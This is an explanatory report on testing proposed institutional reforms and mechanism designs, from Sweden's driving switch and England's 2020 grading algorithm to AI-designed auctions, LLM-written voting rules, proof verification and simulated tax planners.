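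Ofqual had known that the model would treat some strong pupils at historically weak schools unfairly. It estimated that this would affect about 0.2% of grades and relied on appeals to correct them. Three days before the results, HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), from a higher education think tank, warned that appeals would not correct these grades, because Ofqual could reject an appeal on the grounds that it had followed its own rules. Scotland withdrew a similar model the next day, but England still published its results.

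In a statement to a parliamentary committee, Ofqual (2020) argued that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Its analysis had found no widening of the gap between richer and poorer pupils, but it said pupils would not accept a lower grade without having had the chance to sit the exam. It also pointed out that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had dropped their models. Ofqual had an interest in saying that its design was not to blame. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, all four models rested on similar ideas, so their failure does not show that a very different model would have failed too.

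### Scott's explanation

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that the worst disasters of this kind occur when four conditions all hold. First, governments simplify what they govern. To tax people or manage land, officials need surnames, maps and uniform measures, and they ignore whatever these tasks don't require. Second, some reformers become so confident in science and planning that they treat the simplified picture as a sufficient basis for rebuilding society. Third, the state has enough power to impose the plan, and fourth, the public is too weak to resist it.

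Scott argues that these plans fail because every working institution depends on practical knowledge that the plan leaves out. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single type of tree. The first generation grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Hayek had made a similar point about prices, but Scott applied it to forests, farms and cities.

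Sri Lanka fits this account well, since a president imposed a ban that most farmers expected to reduce their harvest. England's exam grading policy supports the fourth premise, because public protest ended it within days. California fits badly, because its reformers wanted to replace central control with a market, and the worst flaw was in the market rules they wrote, which outsiders could read.

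The main objection to Scott is that he chose his cases because they failed. Many successful reforms also simplified and standardised, and governments imposed some of them by force. Revolutionary France introduced the metric system, and mass vaccination depends on the kind of records that Scott distrusted. A reader who sees only failed projects can't tell whether their shared features caused the failures. Scott anticipated this objection by saying that he was not against planning as such, and he acknowledged that standardised records help officials detect new diseases. His claim is about all four conditions together. Testing it would require counting the projects that met all four and still succeeded, which Scott did not do.

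### Sweden changes sides

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters had wanted to stay on the left. Parliament voted for the change in 1963 anyway, because all of Sweden's land neighbours drove on the right and cross-border traffic was growing. Delay had raised the cost from an estimated 16 million kronor in 1943 to over 600 million, or about $120 million, by 1967.

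The government spent the four years after the vote preparing. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* describes simulator experiments in which drivers who tried driving on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than drivers who had never tried it. The planners therefore advised against early practice. Workers painted white road markings for the new system beside the yellow ones for the old, and drivers switched from following yellow to following white on the day of the change.

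The authorities also lowered speed limits and said they would raise them again depending on the number of accidents. Some experts predicted a high accident rate that would slowly fall, and others a moderate one that would rise before it fell. Neither group was quite right, because in the first two months fatal accidents were well below the usual level and total accidents were about average. More cyclists and moped riders than usual were injured in the first few weeks. By the end of October the authorities had raised the limits on motorways and rural roads. Insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to their old level after two years, according to MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road*. Safety probably improved because people drove more carefully for a while.

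Sweden could not have switched to driving on the right in stages. Driving on the right is safe only if everyone else does it, so moving a tenth of the drivers would have caused crashes without showing how the full change would work. The same problem arises with any rule that works only when people share it. The American residency match had to put all its applicants through the new procedure in the same year, because two separate procedures could have given the same hospital post to two people. Britain changed its currency to decimal on one day in 1971, but it had put some of the new coins into circulation three years earlier. A country that has to switch all at once can often still do much of the preparation in stages.

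### What separates the two groups

Preparation explains the different outcomes better than size or planning time. Sweden had done most of the necessary work before it switched, whereas Santiago launched without its bus lanes and Sri Lanka without enough organic fertiliser. Sweden's switch affected about 8 million people, more than the 6 million in Santiago, and Santiago's planners had over five years after starting their design in 2001.

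Incentives under the new rules also differed. Once everyone else in Sweden was driving on the right, each driver had an urgent reason to do the same. In California a generator could earn more by making a shortage worse, and the English probation companies lost money when they invested in a service that was bringing in too little work. Swedish planners could also learn from countries that had already switched, including Canada in 1922 and Ethiopia in 1964, though these had far fewer vehicles. California's planners had no earlier example of their combination of rules to learn from.

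Sweden could count accidents within days and keep speeds low until it was satisfied with the results. The probation ministry had to wait years for data on reoffending, and Sri Lanka could not recover a lost growing season. Quick feedback does not guarantee success, because the harm may come first. Ofqual saw the reaction to its grades almost at once, but by then they had disrupted university admissions. It could still change the grades, which kept the harm far smaller than in Sri Lanka.

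These few famous cases differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from them which of these features matters most. Economists have modelled when gradual reform is better than immediate reform, and the answer depends partly on whether one part of the reform can work without the rest. A minister who receives a proposal to change everything on one day can ask why it can't happen in stages and which preparations must be finished first. Santiago's government could have answered the second question from its own plan and postponed the launch until the lanes were ready.

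## Sorting a proposal by how well its results can be foreseen

An authority can't give every proposal years of testing, and some proposals don't need it. The record of designed markets and large reforms suggests six questions to ask first:

1. How far is the proposal from rules that somebody has already tried?
2. Does the authority know who will take part and what they will be free to do?
3. Who could gain by gaming the new rules?
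4. How soon, and how accurately, can the authority measure the results?
5. Does the proposal depend on other rules or preparations changing too?
6. What is the reversal cost, meaning the cost of going back to the old rules, including losses that nobody can undo?

Several past failures had flaws that were easy to find. For example, winning bidders in Medicare's auction were free to withdraw, and Santiago's bus network depended on lanes that the city had not built.

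Gaming has become harder to rule out because participants can use AI too. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) cites earlier work in which neural networks manipulated existing voting rules effectively, even with limited information. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a test that an authority could use. The researchers give a language model a set of preferences, a voting rule and information about the election, then check whether it finds a false ballot that gets it a better result. They separately count attempts that fail because the model miscalculated the rule.

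Governments may be able to reverse more of their policies, and at lower cost, than they tend to think. The legal scholar Listokin argues in *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008) that the main obstacle to undoing a policy is unrecoverable spending, more than catastrophe or political inertia.

### Why uncertainty grows with distance

Callander's *Searching for Good Policies* (2008) models how people search for a good policy when they can't predict results exactly. A version appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2011. Callander's *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (2011) applies the same idea to new products.

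Suppose a city can set a road charge at any level, and each level leads to some amount of traffic. The model treats the line connecting charges to traffic as a Brownian motion, a random path that slopes in an expected direction but wanders up and down. The city knows the general slope and how much the path tends to wander, but it knows the actual traffic only for charges it has tried.

Let b be the gap between present traffic and the level the city wants, m the expected improvement for each unit of change, and s the variance that each unit adds. The city minds large misses much more than small ones, so it counts the square of the final gap as its loss. After a step of size d, the expected loss is

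(b − md)² + sd.

The squared part is the gap the city expects to remain, and sd is the price of uncertainty, which rises with every unit of distance. The loss is smallest at

d = b/m − s/(2m²),

or at no change if that is negative. With b = 10 and m = 1, the results are:

| Variance per unit (s) | Best step | Expected loss after the best step | Expected loss after a step of 10 | Chance that the best step leaves a bigger gap than now |
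|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 | 40 | 10% |
| 16 | 2 | 96 | 160 | 36% |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 200 | None |

If the city could predict results exactly, it would take a step of 10 and close the gap. When s is 4, it should take a step of only 8, because the last two units would add more risk than improvement. When s is 20, it should not change the charge at all, even though traffic is just as far from the city's target.

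In the model, with s at 16, doubling the gap from 10 to 20 raises the best step from 2 to 12. Callander found that the best early changes are often large and later ones are smaller. The model therefore doesn't support the common advice to take only small steps.

Later changes can be smaller because they often fall between two policies that the city has already tried. Suppose s is 4, and the step of 8 overshoots, turning a gap of 10 into a gap of −6. The path has to pass through both known points, and the best guess for any charge between them lies on the straight line that joins them, which crosses zero at a step of 5. The variance at any point between them is s times the product of its distances to the two known points, divided by the distance between the two. At a step of 5 this is 4 × 5 × 3 / 8, or 7.5, compared with 20 before the city tried the step of 8.

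Bad luck can also end the search too early. If b is 3 and s is 4, the best first step is 1. About a quarter of the time, this step leaves a gap of more than 3.25. The city then does better to return to the old charge than to go further, so it learns nothing more. In Callander's simulations, with m at 1 and s at 4, policy got stuck at a disappointing result in 17% to 50% of runs, depending on the starting gap.

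### What the model takes for granted

The most doubtful assumption is that the city knows s. Suppose s is really 16, but an adviser estimates it at 4. The city takes a step of 8 and its expected loss is 132, compared with 100 if it had done nothing. If s is really 4 and the adviser estimates it at 16, the city takes a step of 2 and its expected loss is 72, compared with 36 for the best step. Each mistake raises the expected loss by 36 over that of the best step, but only the overconfident estimate leaves the city worse off on average than if it had done nothing.

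Callander found that people who are unsure of m start changing policy at the same point but take smaller steps. To estimate s, a city needs several earlier changes of a similar kind and a record of what people expected from each. A new institution has no such record, and a single result is weak evidence. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a related case, in which someone who keeps failing can't tell whether the approach is wrong or the problem is hard. In this model, the best strategy alternates between new approaches and ones abandoned earlier, whereas someone who knew the difficulty would never go back. A minister whose first reform disappoints has a similar doubt, and shouldn't permanently discard the design because of one bad result.

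Distance from tried rules is a poor guide on its own to how well a proposal's results can be foreseen, because the model also assumes that the path is fixed and has no sudden jumps. Participants who learn to game the rules can shift the path after the city has measured it. A small change can also cause a jump by moving people from one equilibrium to another, as in the earlier tax example.

### Two proposals from AI systems

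Two recent proposals show how the questions apply to new cases. In an auction, the reserve price is the lowest bid at which the seller has to sell. In *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Foster and Ødegaard (2026) trained a language model to set the reserve from the text of a listing. They used about 65,800 used-car auctions held between 2014 and 2023, half for training and half for testing. In the test, the model's lower reserves in 4,194 auctions would have turned bids worth $266.7 million into automatic sales, while its higher reserves in another 4,194 would have put $101.0 million of sales at risk. The net gain of about $166 million equals 14.6% of the revenue from the existing reserves.

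This forecast assumes that people would have bid the same amounts under the new reserves. It also leaves out the private deals that the site helps sellers and highest bidders negotiate after failed auctions, so some of the unsold cars may have sold anyway. But almost all the recommended reserves were within the range of bids on similar cars. The average bidder took part in four or five auctions, too few to gain much from bidding low to lower future reserves, though one took part in 1,758. An auction lasts about a week, and the site could go back to the old reserves for its next listings.

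The other proposal concerns participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects a city should fund. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) had a language model write voting rules as computer code, kept the best and asked the model for variations on them. They trained and tested the rules on ballots from 617 real votes. In one set of tests on 225 votes with at least 1,000 voters each, the new rules achieved 81% of the highest possible voter satisfaction, compared with 80% for the best established fair rule. The new rules scored slightly lower on fairness, at 0.90 out of 1 compared with 0.93.

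One of these rules gives each project a score of

√a / (1 + c/B),

where a is the share of voters who approve of it, c is its cost and B is the city's budget. The city funds projects in order of score until it can't afford any more. Suppose the budget is 100,000. A park that costs 50,000 and has 49% approval scores 0.47. A playground that costs 20,000 and has 36% approval scores 0.50, so it comes first. If the park's backers split it into two projects of 25,000 and each keeps its 49% approval, both halves score 0.56 and overtake the playground. The recorded ballots can't show how many backers would try this, because nobody was proposing projects under this rule at the time.

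The ballots may be a poor guide in other ways. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that an earlier machine-learned system's accuracy on new votes depended critically on changes in the voters and the size of the vote. Thach and colleagues trained their rules on small votes, and the results held up well on large ones, but those voters had also cast their ballots under other rules.

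### Three classes and their minimum tests

An authority shouldn't add up the six answers as points, because a good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. The probation ministry knew which companies it had hired, but it still had to wait for the reoffending data.

A proposal is high-risk if the authority could not realistically reverse it, or if serious harm could occur before anyone measured it. Any other proposal needs a trial first if it differs greatly from rules already tried, if it depends on other changes, or if nobody can list what participants may do. It also needs a trial if the number of people who could gain by gaming it is large enough to alter the result. Proposals that meet none of these conditions are routine.

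For a routine proposal, the authority should check the rules as written and test them on past data if there is any. It can then put them into use with a stop rule, which sets in advance the measured result at which the authority will halt or reverse the change.

If a proposal needs a trial first, the authority should also ask people and AI systems to try to game it. It should then pilot the rules on part of the real population, with a comparison group where possible. If the pilot succeeds, the authority can extend the rules in stages.

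A high-risk proposal has to pass all these tests, and its pilot has to last until the main result is available. The authority should also set aside money to reverse the change and get approval from someone who did not commission the proposal. For a change that has to happen everywhere at once, like Sweden's switch to driving on the right, the authority has to rely on finished preparations and evidence from places that have already made the change instead of a full pilot.

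| Question | Residency match, 1998 | Probation reform, 2015 | AI-set auction reserves | AI-written budget voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from tried rules | Small | Large, with no completed pilot | Small | Moderate: a new formula for familiar ballots |
| Participants and actions | Known | Companies known, but not how much work courts would send | Known | Voters known, but not how backers would design projects |
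| Who could gain by gaming | Very few applicants | Companies that save money by doing less | A few frequent bidders | Backers who split large projects |
| Time to measure results | One annual match | About two years for reoffending | About a week | Funding at once, gaming by the next vote |
| Other changes needed | Few | A new public service for high-risk offenders | None | Rules on what counts as one project |
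| Reversal cost | Low | At least £171 million | Low, though sold cars stay sold | Low until building starts |
| Class | Routine | High-risk | Routine | Trial first |

The two older cases are easier to sort with hindsight, since nobody knew in 2013 what ending the probation contracts early would cost. But reoffending data were slow to arrive, which was reason enough to class that reform as high-risk at the time.

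### When a better AI lowers the uncertainty

A more capable AI designer can improve a proposal without making its results easier to foresee. In Callander's model, this raises m and leaves s unchanged. With b at 10 and s at 16, doubling m from 1 to 2 raises the best step from 2 to 3 and cuts the expected loss from 96 to 64. A better design can therefore justify a somewhat larger change.

An authority can assume a lower s if the AI system finds something that people can check. The system may find that another country has already tried a similar rule, so officials can look up what happened, or it may find a loophole that the designers can close. A good forecasting record also supports a lower s, provided the system made its forecasts before the results came in, the forecasts concerned rule changes in similar institutions, and the participants had AI systems of comparable ability. A system that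 is good at proving theorems can work out what the written rules imply, but this skill is little evidence that it can predict how people will respond to them.

A narrow range around a forecast is weak evidence of a low s. Foster and Ødegaard's median reserve is $20,686, and a typical 95% interval is only about $700 wide. But the interval is calculated from a fixed assumption about what each car is worth to its seller, which the data do not record. They set this value at 47% of the expected second-highest bid because that made the model's sale rate match the real one. At 20%, the median reserve would be about $11,000, and at 80% it would be about $33,000.

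### Whether sorting favours the status quo

Under the six questions, old rules stay in force until new ones are shown to work, and people already tend to prefer what they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60% chose to keep it, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and only 6% chose the reliable service.

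Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias, which they developed for debates about enhancing human intelligence. If people object to both raising and lowering some quantity, they should explain why they think the present level is better than any nearby, since few levels are. An auction site that rejected both higher and lower reserve prices would have to give such an explanation. The test is less useful for voting systems, because replacing one system with another has no obvious opposite. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is also weaker for large changes, and that risk or losses from switching can justify keeping things as they are.

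In Callander's model, risk can justify keeping the existing rules. When s is 20, the city should keep its present charge even though traffic is far from the level it wants, because changing the charge in either direction adds uncertainty. Defenders of the old rules could misuse this argument by exaggerating s, so they should have to support their estimate with the same kind of evidence as the proposer.

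Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is also meant to account for risk and the burden of switching. Suppose an epidemic leaves a court short of judges, and the court adopts a simpler procedure to keep waiting times from growing. If nobody would want the old procedure back when the judges return, the test suggests that the simpler one would have been worth adopting without the epidemic. But by then the court has seen how the simpler procedure works. People's reluctance to go back may reflect what they have learned, so it doesn't show that the risk was worth taking at the start.

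Caution also has drawbacks. In *The Risk of Failure*, Callander and Matouschek (2019) modelled risk-averse people who learn by trial and error, and found that poor performers can stop experimenting and so never learn how to improve. Listokin argues that, among reversible policies, governments should prefer those with uncertain results, other things being equal, because they can drop the failures and keep the successes. Listokin recommends caution when a policy cannot be reversed.

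An authority can reduce the bias by asking the same six questions about its existing rules, since an old rule can also be easy to game or slow to show harm. It should also set a deadline for deciding on each proposal that needs a trial. Without one, officials who dislike a proposal can keep asking for more tests and never have to explain why they are rejecting it.

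## Checking the proposed rules by proof and computation

Some properties of a proposal follow from the rules as written, so an authority can check them before anyone uses the proposal. It can find out whether the rules could ever give one place to two people, spend more than the budget or reward somebody for lying. Researchers also build such checks into a search for new rules, so that a computer proposes and tests a mechanism in the same process.

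### Searching for rules by computer

In automated mechanism design, people state an objective and some constraints, and a computer looks for the rules that score best on the objective while meeting the constraints. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed this in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002) as a way to create a mechanism for the setting at hand.

Suppose two bidders want three items, and each item is worth one of five amounts to each bidder. A bidder then has 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, possible sets of values, and the two bidders together have 15,625 combinations. The computer treats the mechanism as a table with a row for each combination, and fills in who gets what and who pays how much. For every row and each bidder, it must also ensure that none of the 124 possible lies would leave the bidder better off, which comes to nearly 3.9 million constraints.

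Conitzer and Sandholm showed that, in settings without payments, the search is NP-complete if the rules must pick a definite outcome every time, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. If the rules may use lotteries, the search becomes tractable, and the best rules do at least as well on the objective as the best rules without lotteries. But the tables still grow very quickly. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Dütting, Feng and colleagues found that a table for two bidders and three items took 69 hours to fill.

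Their own system, RegretNet, replaces the table with two neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers. One network takes the bids and gives the chance that each bidder gets each item. The other sets each bidder's payment, which never exceeds the expected value of that bidder's items, based on their bid. The designers supply sample values from a distribution they assume real bidders' values follow. For each sample, the software looks for every bidder's most profitable lie by changing the bid in small steps. It then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and make those lies less profitable, and repeats.

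RegretNet took just over nine hours on the problem that had taken 69 hours. It also produced auctions for five bidders and ten items, when exact theory covered only two bidders and two items.

### Measuring the gain from lying

Regret is the most that a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4, and all bid honestly. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so the top bidder pays 10 for something worth 10 to them and gains nothing. They could have bid just over 7, still won, and gained almost 3, so their regret is about 3.

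In a second-price auction, the same bidder pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would give the same result, and a bid below 7 would lose the painting, so the bidder's regret is 0. The other two bidders have no regret in either auction, because they could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to them.

A mechanism is truthful if regret is zero for every participant and every combination of values. RegretNet works with an average instead. Let u(v, r, w) be the gain of a bidder who has values v and reports r when the others report w. RegretNet tries to bring the average of

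[highest u(v, r, w) over all reports r] − u(v, v, w)

down to zero across the assumed distribution of values.

Average regret can be low even when bidders can sometimes gain a lot by lying. If the average is 0.001, a bidder may be able to gain 0.1 in one case out of a hundred, and a bidder who works out which cases those are can lie only in them. The average can also be wrong for real bidders if their values don't follow the assumed distribution.

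Measured regret also depends on how well the software searches for lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems of this type with one another's search settings, in auctions with three bidders and ten items. One system had a measured regret of 0.005 with its own settings and 0.144 with another system's, although the auction had not changed. For another system, in auctions with five bidders, measured regret rose from 0.00015 with a three-hour search to 0.0052 with a nine-day search.

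The search settings that exposed the most regret in one system found only a quarter as much on RegretNet as RegretNet's own settings did. A reviewer should therefore run several different searches and keep the largest result, though even these may miss a profitable lie. Finding one proves that the mechanism is not truthful, and anyone can confirm it by running the rules once with the truthful report and once with the lie.

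You et al. recommend first testing lies about one item at a time. With 1,000 possible bids on each of ten items, this takes 10,000 trials per bidder, whereas testing every combination would take 10³⁰. The true regret is at least as large as the gain from the most profitable of these lies, and the software can start a wider search from all of them.

### Making the rules exactly truthful

In *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), a neural network calculates a menu of items and prices for each bidder, using only the other bidders' bids. The mechanism then gives the bidder whichever option is best according to their own bid. A false bid can't change the bidder's own menu, so it can only lead to a worse choice. A second-price auction works the same way. The bidder who values the painting at 10 can buy it for 7 or get nothing and pay nothing.

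Two bidders may choose the same item. GemNet's training discourages such clashes, and a second program then raises prices until none remains at any point on a grid of possible bids. The program leaves a safety margin, based on how fast the network's output can change, which also rules out clashes between grid points. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting auction is exactly truthful.

With two bidders and five items, GemNet earned 2.31, compared with 2.28 for the best earlier truthful method and 2.44 for RegretNet. RegretNet's figure assumes honest bids, but its bidders can gain by lying, so real bidders might pay less.

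In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) tested what happens to RegretNet when nobody can gain by lying. They studied auctions of a single item among bidders whose values are related. Such an auction is truthful if a winner would still win with any higher bid and pays the lowest bid that would have won. They kept their networks small enough for a computer to search every possible bid for a violation, rather than just a sample. If the search finds none, the auction is provably truthful. If it finds one, the designers can train the network on that case or raise the winner's price until the violation disappears.

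Guo and colleagues compared each auction's revenue with an upper limit that truthful auctions generally cannot reach. With two bidders, the truthful version of RegretNet fell 2.7% short of the limit on average and earned more than the standard hand-made auctions. With five bidders, it fell 2.8% short and earned less than the standard auctions, which came within 2.4%. Their own method came within 0.3% of the limit with two bidders and 0.9% with five. However, their exact search needs tiny networks, and they tested it on no more than five bidders.

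Another suggestion is to check an existing mechanism by training a small network to imitate it and then proving properties of the network. That proof would cover only the imitation, so an authority would still have to show that the original behaves the same way.

### Rules that language models write

People can't read a rule stored in a neural network's numbers, so some recent systems use a language model to write the rule as short computer code. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) describes one such system. The researchers wrote most of the program and left one function blank, such as the one that decides who wins an auction. A language model fills it in, a repair step written by people adjusts the rule so that participants gain nothing by lying, and the software scores the result on simulated bids. As with the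 budget-voting rules, the software then prompts the model for variations, often hundreds of times.

In one task, the model had to write a rule for returning auction payments to the bidders when there is no seller to keep them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method, LLMMech, to write rules for placing facilities such as clinics along a line. People report where they live, and each wants a clinic close by. The table compares these rules, and the participatory budgeting rules described earlier, with the alternatives the researchers tested.

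| Task | Measure | Best hand-made rule | Best neural network | Best language-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds among four bidders | Amount returned (higher is better) | 0.494 | 0.625 | 0.592 |
| Auction for two bidders with related values | Revenue (higher is better) | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| Two clinics, five people spread evenly | Average distance (lower is better) | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
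| Four clinics, five people mostly near one end | Average distance (lower is better) | 0.0031 | 0.0019 | 0.0027 |
| Budget votes with at least 1,000 voters | Fairness (higher is better) | 0.96 | Not tested | 0.90 |

The language models' rules beat the hand-made ones in three of these five tests and the neural networks in one. The language model reached the refund score of 0.592 only when it had a neural network to imitate; without one, the best score was 0.584. In the budget votes, the fairest established rule achieved only 69% of the highest possible voter satisfaction, compared with 81% for the generated rule. A simple rule that starts by funding the most approved projects achieved 97%, but its fairness score was only 0.69. The generated rule is a compromise between these two, and a city could reasonably prefer either of them.

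Some of LLMMech's best scores came from rules that people could manipulate. In one test with five people and two clinics, the average distance was 0.023, the same as if the planner had known where everyone lived and chosen the best sites. But one person could have reduced their own distance by about 0.004 on average by lying.

The rule that scored 0.052 looked safer, because nobody had gained from any of the lies in the test. It lines people up, divides them into a left and a right group, and puts a clinic at each group's weighted median, the point with half the group's weight on either side. With the five people and the weights used in training, the clinics always go to the first and fourth person, and nobody gains by lying. After studying the rule, Thach and colleagues constructed a six-person case in which someone does gain by lying.

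Suppose the six live 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 km along a road, and the planner gives each of the first three five times the weight of each of the others. The clinics go to 1 and 12, so the person at 10 travels 2 km. If that person claims to live at 11.5, they join the right-hand group and outweigh everyone else in it combined. That group's clinic then moves to 11.5, which is 1.5 km from their home.

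Readable code made this flaw easier to find, but a reviewer has to read the whole program. One function from Liu and colleagues' experiments looked like an ordinary auction with a reserve price of 0.5, but the repair step then changed the prices, and the auction earned more than the ordinary version.

A language model that produces a known rule may also be repeating it from its training data. An older model needed about 200 attempts to find a famous formula for the best auction. More capable models gave the formula within two attempts and explained the theory behind it, but their success is little evidence that they could solve a problem without a published answer.

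### Convincing false proofs

An AI system can supply a proof with its proposal, but even a well-written proof may be wrong. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, tried three ways of checking such work on the problem of designing incentives that stop students and lecturers from manipulating grades. In the first, one model wrote a careful proof and checked it alone. In the second, a model from another company tried to refute each claim, while Koren judged the objections and ran simulations. In the third, a team of AI agents marked every gap in their arguments, and a reviewing agent had to approve each result.

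The second model exposed three false claims. One was that payments to lecturers would balance without outside money, which was impossible. Another was that a correction to grades removed an incentive in every case, when it did so only on average. In the third approach, the reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading because a lecturer who always reported the same expected grade would have scored higher (−1.13) than an honest one (−1.35).

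The model that had worked alone wrote the most polished of the three documents, and nobody had tested its claims. Because this was one problem with one person in charge, it shows that such errors occur but not how often. Koren also warns that the paper's own mathematics remains unverified, and cites a 2025 test in which the best model produced "proofs" of false theorems about 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an authority can't tell from the writing whether it has received a bad proof.

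It can ask who tried to refute the proof and what they found. The hostile model in Koren's experiment also raised many false alarms, such as treating a standard convention as an error. The objections worth acting on gave a counterexample or identified a step that did not follow.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and results it has already checked. AI systems have greatly reduced the work of writing these proofs. In one project that Koren describes, software turned large parts of a topology textbook into about 130,000 lines of mathematics that a proof assistant can check, in roughly two weeks.

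Koren notes that economists do not yet routinely write incentives and equilibria in this form. But many mechanisms are far shorter than a textbook, and properties such as truthfulness and staying within a budget are easy to define. An authority can now reasonably ask for a machine-checked proof that a short rule has such properties.

Other properties are much harder to check. Even approximating the highest-revenue auction for three or more bidders with related values is hard, so Guo and colleagues compared their auctions with an upper limit on revenue. Checking whether the result of a budget vote meets standard definitions of fairness also becomes impractical as the number of projects and voters grows. An authority may have to settle for a limit on how bad the result can be, or for tests on many past votes.

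Even a correct proof can be about the wrong rule. If the formal definitions for a budget vote treat the list of projects as fixed, the computer could accept a proof that voters cannot gain by misreporting, even though backers could still split a park into two projects, as in the earlier example. A person therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem and confirm that they match the code the authority will run, but can leave the steps of the proof to the computer.

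### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can put four questions to any proposal that comes with a proof or a test score:

1. Is the objective the one people want?
2. Which assumptions does the proof use?
3. Can a hostile search find a profitable manipulation?
4. Can the authority explain the rules to the people who will use them?

A computer optimises for the objective it is given, even when a person would have questioned it. Wang and colleagues tested auctions of two items to two bidders, with each bidder's value for each item equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Selling each item by second-price auction earned 0.667 in total, and adding the best reserve price of 0.5 raised this to 0.833. But with that reserve, each item goes unsold a quarter of the time, so a government that wants companies to use its radio frequencies may prefer to earn less.

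Sometimes the objective is a substitute for what people want. Thach and colleagues devised their own fairness score for budget votes because in some votes no outcome can satisfy the property they wanted. The score covers groups of voters who agree on certain projects and whose combined share of the budget would pay for those projects. It measures how close the worst-off member of each group comes to the satisfaction the projects would have given, then averages the results. Because the score is an average, a rule can reach 0.90 even when some of these groups get nothing.

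The proposer should list a proof's assumptions in plain words, and the reviewer should mark the ones for which there is evidence. For example, the proof that a second-price auction is truthful covers one bidder changing one bid. If the bidders who value the painting at 10 and 7 agree that the one who values it at 7 will stay away, the price falls from 7 to 4, and they can share the 3 saved. Every bidder still has zero regret, because regret does not include gains from acting together.

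Someone other than the proposer should run the hostile search. It should cover everything participants will be free to do, including colluding, withdrawing and bidding under a second name. It should also include numbers of participants the designers did not use, since the flaw in the clinic rule appeared when a sixth person joined.

For the last question, the reviewer can check whether a participant could work out their result from the published rules, their own report and the relevant public figures. Someone who can do that can also spot a mistake and appeal, which may justify giving up a little performance. In Liu and colleagues' auction, the neural network earned only about half a percent more than the readable rule. In their refund task, the network returned about 6% more, so the choice is harder.

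A proposal that passes all four checks may still not work as proved, because a proof only shows what follows from its assumptions, and people may not satisfy them. A school admissions procedure may be proved to give families nothing to gain by misreporting their preferences, but some will misreport anyway, as participants in such matches sometimes do. Others may not know enough about the schools to rank them. If a computer has learned tax rules from simulated people, any proof about those rules also assumes that real taxpayers behave like the simulated ones.

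## Trying the rules on simulated people and paid volunteers

A proof can show that nobody gains by lying in an auction, but not how hard people will work under a new tax or how long they will keep paying into a shared fund. Designers study such questions with simulated participants, computer models that stand in for people. Some then pay volunteers to take part in a small version of the institution.

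In many of these simulations, a program called the planner sets the rules. The simulated participants act under those rules for many rounds, and each one changes its behaviour to raise a score that its designers defined. The planner then changes the rules to raise its own score, and the participants adapt again. If both sides change equally fast, the planner keeps fitting its rules to behaviour that the participants have already abandoned. Researchers therefore let the participants' behaviour settle before each change of rules, or introduce the changes gradually.

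### Taxes in a game of wood and stone

An early system of this kind set taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which four simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for coins. The most skilled worker earned 22 coins per house and the least skilled 11. The workers learned by trial and error, and the two least skilled gave up building and sold materials instead, although nobody had programmed them to specialise. At the start of each of the game's ten tax years, the planner set a rate for each of seven income brackets. It shared the revenue equally among the workers.

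The planner's score was total income multiplied by equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same number of coins and 0 if one worker has them all. If the workers end up with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the total is 100 and equality is 0.67, so the score is 67. If a tax leaves them with 18, 22, 24 and 26 instead, the total falls to 90 but equality rises to 0.90, and the score is 81. The planner would choose the tax, though a government that cared more about total income might not.

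The researchers compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate at each level of income to

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here G is the value the government places on an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The number a depends on how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The elasticity, e, measures how much people's incomes fall when they keep less of what they earn. In the 2020 simulations, the planner scored 16% higher than the formula.

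The formula's tax rate depends heavily on e. With G at 0.2 and a at 2, the rate is 31% if e is 0.87 and 12% if e is 3. A revised version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) estimated e at about 0.87 from the workers' incomes, but found that the formula worked best with e at about 3. The formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect the others. In the game, a higher tax on the most skilled worker led that worker to buy less wood and stone, so the workers who sold these materials also earned less. A simulation can reveal such indirect effects. The planner still scored higher than the formula with the best value of e, by about 12% with four workers and 9% with ten.

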